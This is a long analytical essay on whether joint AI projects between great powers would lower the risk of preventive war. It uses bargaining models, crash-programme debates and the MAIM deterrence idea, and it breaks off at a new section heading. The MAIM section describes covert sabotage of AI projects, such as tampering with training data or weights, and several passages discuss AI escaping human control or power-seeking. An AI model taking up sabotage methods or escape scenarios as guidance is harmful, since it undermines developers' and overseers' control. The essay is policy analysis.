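# Joint AI projects between great powers and the risk of war

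## How fast AI progress could lead to war, and what a shared project would change

In a joint AI project between great powers, two or more governments own, fund or direct the development of advanced artificial intelligence together. Most proposals involve the United States and China, the two leading countries in the field, and one hope is that a joint project would remove a reason for war. If one country seemed about to gain a permanent lead in power through AI, its rivals might attack while they still could. A rival with a share in the technology would have less to fear. How far this argument holds depends on why states go to war, a question on which political scientists have a fairly exact theory.

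Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they can, though definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also requires that the system can improve itself. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work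 that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

The speed of AI progress matters at least as much for the risk of war as the level it reaches. If AGI took thirty years to turn into superintelligence, rivals would have time to copy it, catch up or adapt. In an intelligence explosion, a small head start could grow into a very wide gap before anyone else could respond. In the extreme case, one state would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others, including by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the state must be able to keep that position indefinitely. They list the routes people usually suggest (new kinds of weapon, devastating cyberattacks, very well designed influence operations) and consider it far from clear that any of them would work. An essay on the LessWrong forum, *Will competition over advanced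 AI lead to war*, puts the chance above 50 per cent that the only country with superintelligence would gain such an advantage. Nobody can settle that disagreement today, so a rival government would have to act on its own guess.

Partners in a joint project could share compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A government can give a partner access to compute by the hour and later cut it off, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights.

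### Five ways to organise the work

In a national project, one state builds the technology for itself. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended one modeled on the Manhattan Project. In a coalition project, a group of allies builds the technology together and leaves out at least one major rival. In a project that includes the main rival, the United States and China would build the same systems together. Under joint rules, each country keeps its own developers, and the governments agree on what those developers may do and how each side will check compliance. Under an agreed halt, nobody builds the most dangerous systems, either for some years or permanently. Joint rules and a halt are not strictly shared projects, because they create nothing that the parties own or run together, but they are the natural alternatives.

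These arrangements affect the gap between the two strongest powers differently. National and coalition projects both leave the rival outside, but a coalition could widen the gap that worries the rival by pooling talent and chips. In a footnote in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller raises the opposite possibility, that a multinational effort without China might still reassure Beijing if Beijing thought America's allies would restrain Washington. This is a weak basis for expecting reassurance, but it is a real difference between a coalition and a purely national effort.

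Joint rules can close the gap or leave it as it is, depending on what they limit. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. This would make each side's military AI easier to observe, but states and companies would still develop AI separately. A halt would stop the gap from growing as long as everyone complied, but it would leave the whole prize to anyone who cheated and got away with it.

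### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys some of what two states are fighting over, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) took the central puzzle about war to be why states with conflicting interests so often fail to reach such a deal.

His illustration is a game in which two players divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, and any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In such a split, each player's share falls between $30 and $70. The width of that range, $40, is the sum of the two players' costs, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal.

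Bargaining sometimes fails because of private information. If each player is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and each knows this about the other. AI seems likely to make the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can give a fair idea of the size of a data centre, but they do not show which algorithms are running inside it.

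An advantage to striking first can also prevent a deal. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 game wins three times out of four. Attacking is then worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55 to either player, and two players who each need at least $55 cannot share $100. If the first attacker wins only 65 per cent of the time, each needs at least $45, so a narrow range of deals is still possible. Fearon thinks the second case is more realistic, and that an advantage to striking first rarely causes a war by itself but leaves less room for other mistakes.

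The most serious obstacle for AI is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later, so other states may not believe its promises. Russia before the First World War is a standard example. German leaders saw Russian military power growing and feared what it would mean for Austria-Hungary, whose interests clashed with Russia's in the Balkans. Russia might have gladly promised restraint in return for being left alone while it was still relatively weak, but as Fearon remarks, the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it was the only cause.

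A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Writers on AI often confuse it with a pre-emptive war, which answers an attack that seems imminent. Preventive war can happen without greed or misunderstanding. In Fearon's analysis, a declining state may attack even when both sides know everything about each other and agree on their relative strength. It may do so even if it doesn't expect the other to invade, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other is stronger.

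Fearon also discussed prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but found this explanation weak because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. He classed the advantage to striking first as one kind of commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, which is a large, rapid shift in power. A first-strike advantage also fits this account, because a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which suddenly shifts power.

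### When a shift in power makes war pay

A small model shows how large the shift in power has to be to lead to war. State A is rising and state B is declining. A prize worth F is at stake in the first of two periods, and a prize worth V in the second. A's chance of winning a war rises from p1 in the first period to p2 in the second. If B starts a war in the first period, the winner takes both prizes.

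B's value for war now is its chance of winning, times everything at stake, less its costs:

(1 − p1)(F + V) − cB

Now take the best peace B could hope for. In the first period A can hand over all of F, and that is the most it has to give. In the second period A will be able to fight for an expected p2V − cA, where cA is its cost of a later war, so it will never settle for less. That leaves at most (1 − p2)V + cA for B. B's best peace is therefore worth

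F + (1 − p2)V + cA

War is the better choice for B when the first expression is larger than the second. Rearranged, the condition is

(p2 − p1)V > p1F + cA + cB

The left side is what B stands to lose from the shift in power. The right side is what A can offer in compensation, which is the share of today's prize that A could expect to win by fighting plus the costs that both sides save by staying at peace. If the loss is larger, no deal that A could be relied on to keep will satisfy B. This is a simplified, two-period form of the condition that Powell derives for rivals who bargain indefinitely. In his version, war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace preserves.

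The table below uses illustrative numbers, as nobody has measured these quantities for AI. In every row, F is 10, V is 100 and p1 is 0.5.

| Case | p2 | Cost of war to each side | (p2 − p1)V | p1F + cA + cB | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast shift in power | 0.95 | 10 | 45 | 25 | War |
| Fast shift, very costly war | 0.95 | 60 | 45 | 125 | Peace |
| Sharing limits the shift | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 25 | Peace |

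The top row shows the commitment problem. Peace would leave 110 to divide, while war would leave only 90. An even split of the 110 would give each side 55, which is better than the 45 that fighting is worth to each. But B would have to receive 45 of its 55 in the second period, when A will give up no more than 15. The two governments therefore cannot reach this deal, even though both can see that it is better.

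If war cost each side 60, as it might with nuclear weapons, they would stay at peace. Any cost above 20 each would be enough. The costs do not have to be equal. Suppose B expects superintelligence to one day let A fight at no cost, so that cA is zero. If attacking A today would still cost B 60, the right side is 65 and B stays at peace. A's existing arsenal protects it during the dangerous period, whatever happens to deterrence afterwards, which Fearon and others disagree about sharply. In a version by Powell, states are patient and war destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake. If war destroys a fifth, power has to shift by more than 25 percentage points before war is worthwhile, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

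In the bottom row the costs are back at 10, and sharing the technology limits A's later chance of victory, p2, to 0.6. A can keep part of its lead without causing a war, since with these numbers peace holds whenever p2 is below 0.75.

The answer depends heavily on V, the value of the later prize, though. If V is 300 instead of 100, the left side of the bottom row rises to 30 and the result is war again, even with sharing. If superintelligence will decide the whole future of the world, as some people expect, V is enormous. A shared project would then have to keep the two sides very nearly equal to prevent war, unless the cost of war grows along with the prize.

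The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains and losses less than present ones. Discounting usually favours peace here. If B counts everything in the second period at 40 per cent of its full value, the top row becomes 18 against 19, and B holds back.

It also leaves out misperception, which could make war more or less likely. B decides using its own estimate of p2, which might be far from the truth. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Quite ordinary doubts about these can be enough to prevent war. If a rival is 80 per cent sure of each, given the ones before it, it puts the chance of all three at about 51 per cent. If it also expects no loss unless all three are true, the left side of the top row falls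 from 45 to about 23, just under the 25 needed for war.

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war for now. But that could change quickly, and they think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's leading systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. More surprisingly, they found that a state seems more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is consistent with the model if the two states switch roles. A country that already has AGI and expects others to catch up is at the peak of its power, so it is the one in decline.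 A shared project that starts early might keep any monopoly from forming, whereas sharing after one side has AGI would require that side to bring about its own decline.

### What sharing could change

In terms of the inequality, a shared project might reduce the risk of war by making p2 smaller, by letting both sides see the true value of p2, or by adding a penalty for breaking the arrangement.

Fearon's article gave a reason to make p2 smaller long before anyone applied the argument to AI. He notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avoid an attack. European powers sometimes did something like this, which they called "compensation", when a state that gained territory let others make gains too. Weights and compute are sources of strength that one state can hand to another, so AI suits such a bargain better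 than, say, a growing population does.

But equal access does not guarantee equal power. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, considers the possibility that China would be content to follow the American lead because it expects to be better at using AGI. If China is right, full sharing could shift the balance of power in its favor, and Washington, rather than Beijing, would have reason to worry. Mueller also warns that sharing technology tends to make a rival less suspicious but more capable of attacking.

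The risk of war also depends on how much each concession shifts the balance of power. Powell analyzes another of Fearon's models, in which states bargain over territory that itself confers military strength. The two sides never fight if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump in the balance, as when one side gains a mountain pass, though Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. States can transfer compute a little at a time, but transferring a leading model's weights seems more like giving up the mountain pass, because the recipient has either all of them or none. This suggests starting with joint access to computers and exchanging weights later, though that is an inference from a model about land.

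The second channel is that a shared project would reveal each side's capabilities. Engineers working on the same systems would know much more about each other's progress than satellites or spies could tell them. This will calm B if it has been overestimating A's lead, but may alarm it if it has been underestimating that lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* favours more transparency on balance, but concedes that a country might become more worried as it learns more about its rival's AI. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, where the government became surer, as it learned more about Hitler's aims, that it was facing an opponent it could not accommodate. Better information prevents wars that come from mistakes, but when the condition for preventive war holds with the true numbers, it will only confirm that the condition holds.

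A penalty for breaking the arrangement works like an extra cost of war for A. Suppose A would lose assets worth k if it turned on B in the second period. Then k is added to the right side of the inequality, and in the top row of the table any k above 20 is enough to prevent war. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could create such a penalty by housing many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and using them remotely. If it broke the arrangement, the host could seize or destroy them.

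The penalty has to depend on A breaking the deal. Patell and Guest explain why money spent up front is a poor signal of restraint: an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack, so it would pay as well, and then wait. By the same logic, the billions that a government spends on a joint laboratory reassure nobody if the money is gone whatever it does next. Only what it would lose by leaving can reassure others. Even then, a sum that looks huge today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made vastly richer, and a country with overwhelming force might take its chips back. Patell and Guest offer a partial answer to the problem of seizure, which is that the host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began. The attacker would then have to hit the victim and the host at the same moment.

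A shared project cannot by itself make promises binding. A partner who pulls ahead inside it can be tempted to seize the assets or run a secret programme beside it. Intentions can also change as new leaders take office or as overwhelming power comes within reach. Patell and Guest point out that verification requires an outsider to know both what a country's known AI systems can do and that it has no powerful systems the outsider doesn't know about. A joint laboratory helps a good deal with the known systems. To rule out unknown ones, the partners would still have to track compute across each other's territory, which is an intrusive thing to ask of a rival.

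Under the project, B can prefer peace even if it doesn't fully trust A. In the bottom row of the table, p2 is 0.6, but it would go back up to 0.95 if A broke out of the arrangement. B still prefers peace as long as it thinks the chance of a breakout is below about 43 per cent. If the later prize is 200 instead of 100, this threshold falls to about 7 per cent.

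## A national crash programme for superintelligence and the claim that rivals would attack it

A crash programme is a government effort to build superintelligence before any other country can. In the model of preventive war, a state that starts one is trying to maximise its future chance of victory, p2. If rivals ever attack over AI, they would probably do so first in response to a crash programme, so much of the debate about that danger has concerned American proposals for one.

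### The case for getting there first

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays urging the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead in AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his main premise, that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. If both are true, coming second to an authoritarian state would be intolerable. Later that year Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

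The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in its 2024 annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's paper. The article puts the cost of the original Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's dollars. Private investors promised more than that in early 2025, when they pledged between $100 billion and $500 billion to the data-centre venture Stargate. But private investment on this scale does not amount to a national crash programme, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race for superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying generally ahead of China in technology.

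Some people who worry about AI safety also want a big American lead, because it would leave more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. With a lead of a year rather than a week, a country could spend six months on safety and still finish first. Washington could also negotiate from a stronger position and oversee an international safety regime that a weaker rival would have good reason to accept.

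Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the safety regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. He also assumes that American leaders would want to use their lead for safety work, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. *Situational Awareness* leaves that choice to whoever is in charge at the time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes further, recommending that a government-led project prepare protocols for an emergency pause and plans for high-stakes diplomacy with adversaries. These preparations would make the project easier to pause, but a rival would still have to guess whether anyone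 intended to pause it.

### The Manhattan trap

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the case for racing and ask what else it implies. The case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The jump in capability would also have to be too fast for other states to foresee the outcome and interfere, and powerful enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.

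If China's leaders are rational and well informed, they know what an American superintelligence would mean for them and have strong reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman think China might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. The attack would only need to destroy enough to remove the American lead. China would be gambling that the United States, which also wants to avoid a nuclear war, would not retaliate with full force.

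The paper considers three reasons China might not attack. First, China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then, Katzke and Futerman say, there is no rival to race against. This seems too quick, because a government might want to get far ahead before its rival notices. Second, the United States might hide the project, but China could watch its energy use, its construction sites and the movements of leading researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, China might hold off because it thinks it can win. That requires a very close race, in which the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. A very close race is therefore the least likely to provoke an attack, but it also removes one of the main reasons for racing.

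Protecting the programme from theft poses a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can copy the model weights, China keeps pace and the programme fails in its purpose, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

A programme that survived all this could still lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is, but they point out that an AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and that the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage leaves little time to develop controls. If the programme kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over foreign armies.

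The argument that rivals would attack depends on the prospect of a decisive advantage. Anyone who justifies racing by that prospect therefore has to take the risk of attack seriously. Someone who doubts the advantage can also dismiss the risk, but then has much less reason to race.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon use the phrase in the title of their 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman think the choice is instead a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races.

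The table shows the United States' payoff from each outcome. China's payoffs mirror these. The trust dilemma column uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and the other column has one of those numbers changed for illustration.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

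In the trust dilemma, the United States gets 10 if both countries hold back and only 2 if it races alone, so it has no reason to break an agreement that China is keeping. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the right-hand column, racing gives a better result in every case.

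Let q be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q to the United States, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If joint restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. The worse a race is for everyone, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors would not have to catch everything.

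The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, here set at 2. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect war, loss of control or tyranny at home to spoil the victory. Aschenbrenner would presumably set it much higher. In another example from the same paper, Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington holds back. If Washington regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint, compared with 11 per cent in the earlier example.

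Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, Patell and Guest's proposal to leave chips in another country as a kind of hostage would not be enough by itself, and the two sides would have to rely on checking on each other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such checks because, although most military AI looks much like civilian AI, a superintelligence project would for now need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that distributed training or better algorithms could make such a project harder to spot, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

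States may also have reason to resist verification. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens its AI work to view while its rival stays closed, which she calls a genuine prisoner's dilemma. Two governments might both prefer restraint and still refuse the openness they need to trust each other.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

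Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that rivals would attack a crash programme, but think this could keep the peace. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to wreck the project.

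Those who expect rivals to attack a national crash programme for superintelligence see two reasons for an attack. If the country that builds the AI keeps control of it, every other country is at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including countries that trusted its intentions. A joint project that gave China a stake in the technology would ease its fear of American domination, but it would not ease the fear of an accident unless China also had a say over speed and safety.

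Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks. It starts with spying on developers' messages, devices and facilities. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody is sure why. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide the sabotage. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

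The sabotage has to come before the project nears completion, but the paper gives no exact trigger. A state should expect an attack as soon as any rival considers the risk unacceptable. Rivals might not have much time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed, and note that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, the project would make about twenty months' worth of progress in the two months a government might take to confirm what was happening.

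The threat of attack deters a crash programme because there is little point in spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that others will ruin. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. A double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, so a government that tried to shut out Chinese spies might also have to shut out many of the people it needs.

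MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A country that starts a crash programme may lose only the programme, rather than the cities it could lose in a nuclear war, and some governments would take that chance. The saboteur may not be risking much either. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that an attacker with almost nothing to lose has little reason not to try, even if the attack will probably fail. The result could be constant low-level attacks rather than a stable standoff.

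The threat of sabotage in return restrains the state that is ahead in the race much more than the one behind. Mueller says a state that is losing might happily trade its rook for the opponent's queen. If China were behind and sabotaged the leading American project, sabotaging a weaker Chinese project in return would be a poor punishment. Mueller's chapter refers, in its discussion of retaliation, to a 2025 commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr on Hendrycks and colleagues' paper.

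In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how vulnerable a large, state-backed project would be to hackers. If AI makes the project's defences good enough to stop cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could stop it only with missiles, and deterrence that depends on missile strikes is dangerously unstable. For now, the evidence favours Hendrycks and colleagues on this point. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies were far from ready to stop capable state spies, and RAND researchers thought they were years away from it. But a government crash programme would presumably try much harder than a company does to keep spies out.

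Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect MAIM to stay stable by itself. They want the powers to agree on what each step of escalation means, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited the superpowers' missile defences. They think the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They also mention joint off-switches. With these measures, MAIM looks much like joint control backed by a threat. They say almost nothing about a jointly run laboratory, except that policymakers have shown less interest in it.

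### Whether superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence

Superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if it could leave a nuclear-armed rival defenceless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might do this by making the oceans "transparent", so that submarines have nowhere to hide, by finding every mobile missile launcher, or by designing a missile defence that works.

Fearon, whose theory of war underlies much of this debate, thinks none of this is likely. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state could escape nuclear vulnerability only with a first strike that destroys virtually all of the enemy's weapons or with a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and hit submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation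 that nobody can rehearse. An AI might devise a brilliant plan, but it would have no data for estimating the odds of success, and a president would be risking whole cities on its guess.

The defender can make its weapons harder to attack at little expense by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, and moving weapons around at random. No intelligence can predict random movements without more information. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling in small bombs along drug-trafficking routes or hiding them on the seabed. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

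Fearon then questions how much superior wealth or conventional power would be worth if nuclear weapons still worked. An AI boom that made America vastly richer would still not let it invade China. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Fearon says it is now more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and how much a country cares can matter as much as how strong it is.

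His argument has gaps, some of which he points out himself. An AI that could control minds would defeat any defence, though nuclear weapons might then be a lesser problem. Countermeasures take time to build, and a smaller improvement in first-strike ability could set off a dangerous arms race or make both sides jumpy in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues object more broadly that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They borrow a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

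That objection is fair about superintelligence itself, but it doesn't fully answer the point about testing. A state may be able to launch a disarming strike and still not dare to do it. But for preventive war, what the leading state would dare to do matters less than what its rival fears.

### What leaders believe, and how to avert an attack

Mueller's main point is that whether leaders attack depends on what they believe about AI, so fear of a disarming strike could push a government into war even if such a strike were unrealistic. He therefore advises the country leading in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential, but recognises that Washington has fairly little influence over this compared with companies trying to attract investment.

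There is little direct evidence about what leaders would do. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war low, and Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. From outside, training a model looks like running a data centre. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample, because the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear escalation at between one in three and one in two.

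Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence, which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2024. States in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The explanation is that, with no treaty to protect other countries' autonomy afterwards, the loser could see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. But the players already took superintelligence seriously, and real leaders would have to be convinced first, so the game is better evidence of what convinced leaders might do than of how likely leaders are to be convinced.

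Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups. One is to "protect and preempt", by hiding, defending, hardening or duplicating AI facilities, or by destroying the rival's means of attack first. Most protection costs money up front and may slow AI progress, and an attacker can target whatever the defender left exposed. The existing American industry is large and spread out, which helps protect it, but a crash programme could remove that advantage. Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme security would probably mean extreme centralisation, which would let an enemy do more damage with a single strike.

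The country running the programme can also "threaten and respond", using the prospect of retaliation to deter an attack. Nuclear and conventional forces probably do a lot to discourage a major missile attack on either country. They are less likely to deter a subtle cyberattack, because the victim may not know who did it or may not consider it worth a war. Putting data centres near civilians would make the threat of retaliation more believable, because an attack on them would look more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend remote sites, to keep cities out of the crossfire. This would save lives if an attack came, but it might also make an attack more tempting.

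The remaining approach, "reassure and reward", makes peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint AI development and technology exchange between American and Chinese firms, more transparency, and deliberately leaving facilities vulnerable. A shared AI project would fit this approach. He considers it ambitious to expect the approach to work between Washington and Beijing at present, but he advises that the benefits should continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A single large handover of technology would not meet those conditions. The approaches also conflict, since a state can't hide and harden its laboratories while leaving them open to attack to reassure a rival.

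### Fast and open, or slow and careful

If mistaken beliefs are the danger, it might be safer to get through the uncertain period quickly, as Kreps argues. She thinks the worst time is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals have or how they will react. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under deep uncertainty. Once AGI arrives, it might help by letting leaders simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and how the other side would interpret them.

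Kreps's argument depends on progress being visible as well as fast. She assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training runs, even if the details stay secret. A crash programme would probably make fast progress but keep it hidden.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. Companies already cut corners to keep up with one another. He notes that external testing periods have shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. The Cold War took a long time and a lot of diplomacy to reach some kind of balance, while the situation in AI can change in weeks. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before humans understand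 what is happening.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so going faster would shorten a long period of doubt. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report that many now expect AGI within a decade. The shorter the wait, the less is gained by shortening it further, and the more relevant Brundage's worry about having no time to prepare. Kreps and Brundage both want more openness, and Brundage also wants common safety standards that outsiders can check.

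### The triple risk, Taiwan and whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk": the United States might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of AI. They argue that losing control could be much worse than the other two, and that this danger makes an AI race different from earlier arms races. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

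Racing could also make an ordinary crisis more dangerous. Weaker nuclear states that think they are falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues think some governments might do this despite recent assurances that humans will stay in charge.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a crisis because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Fearon adds that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack on the island, though he thinks American missile forces could become much more secure even with current technology. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan either side might attack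 the other's AI industry just to weaken or coerce it. Such a war could therefore lead to attacks on data centres even if neither government had thought much about superintelligence. A shared project would not settle who governs Taiwan, so it could reduce this danger only in part, by making the chips less worth fighting over or the balance of power less uncertain.

All of the arguments for an American crash programme depend on the premise that a rival is also racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. In public, at least, China does not obviously talk or act as if it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and AI has not had the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed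 and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes this story.

American behaviour is not entirely consistent with a race either. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips and has conditionally let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China. A government that was sure the winner would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips.

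The evidence about China comes mostly from public sources, which would not reveal a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. They warn that even if Beijing isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a race could start even if neither side wants one. If Washington wrongly puts the chance of Chinese restraint below one in nine, it will race, and China will then have good reason to do the same.

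## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes

The history of nuclear weapons is the best historical evidence on whether fear of a rival's decisive weapon leads to war. Governments have considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes far more often than they have tried it, and no great power has attacked another's in peacetime.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

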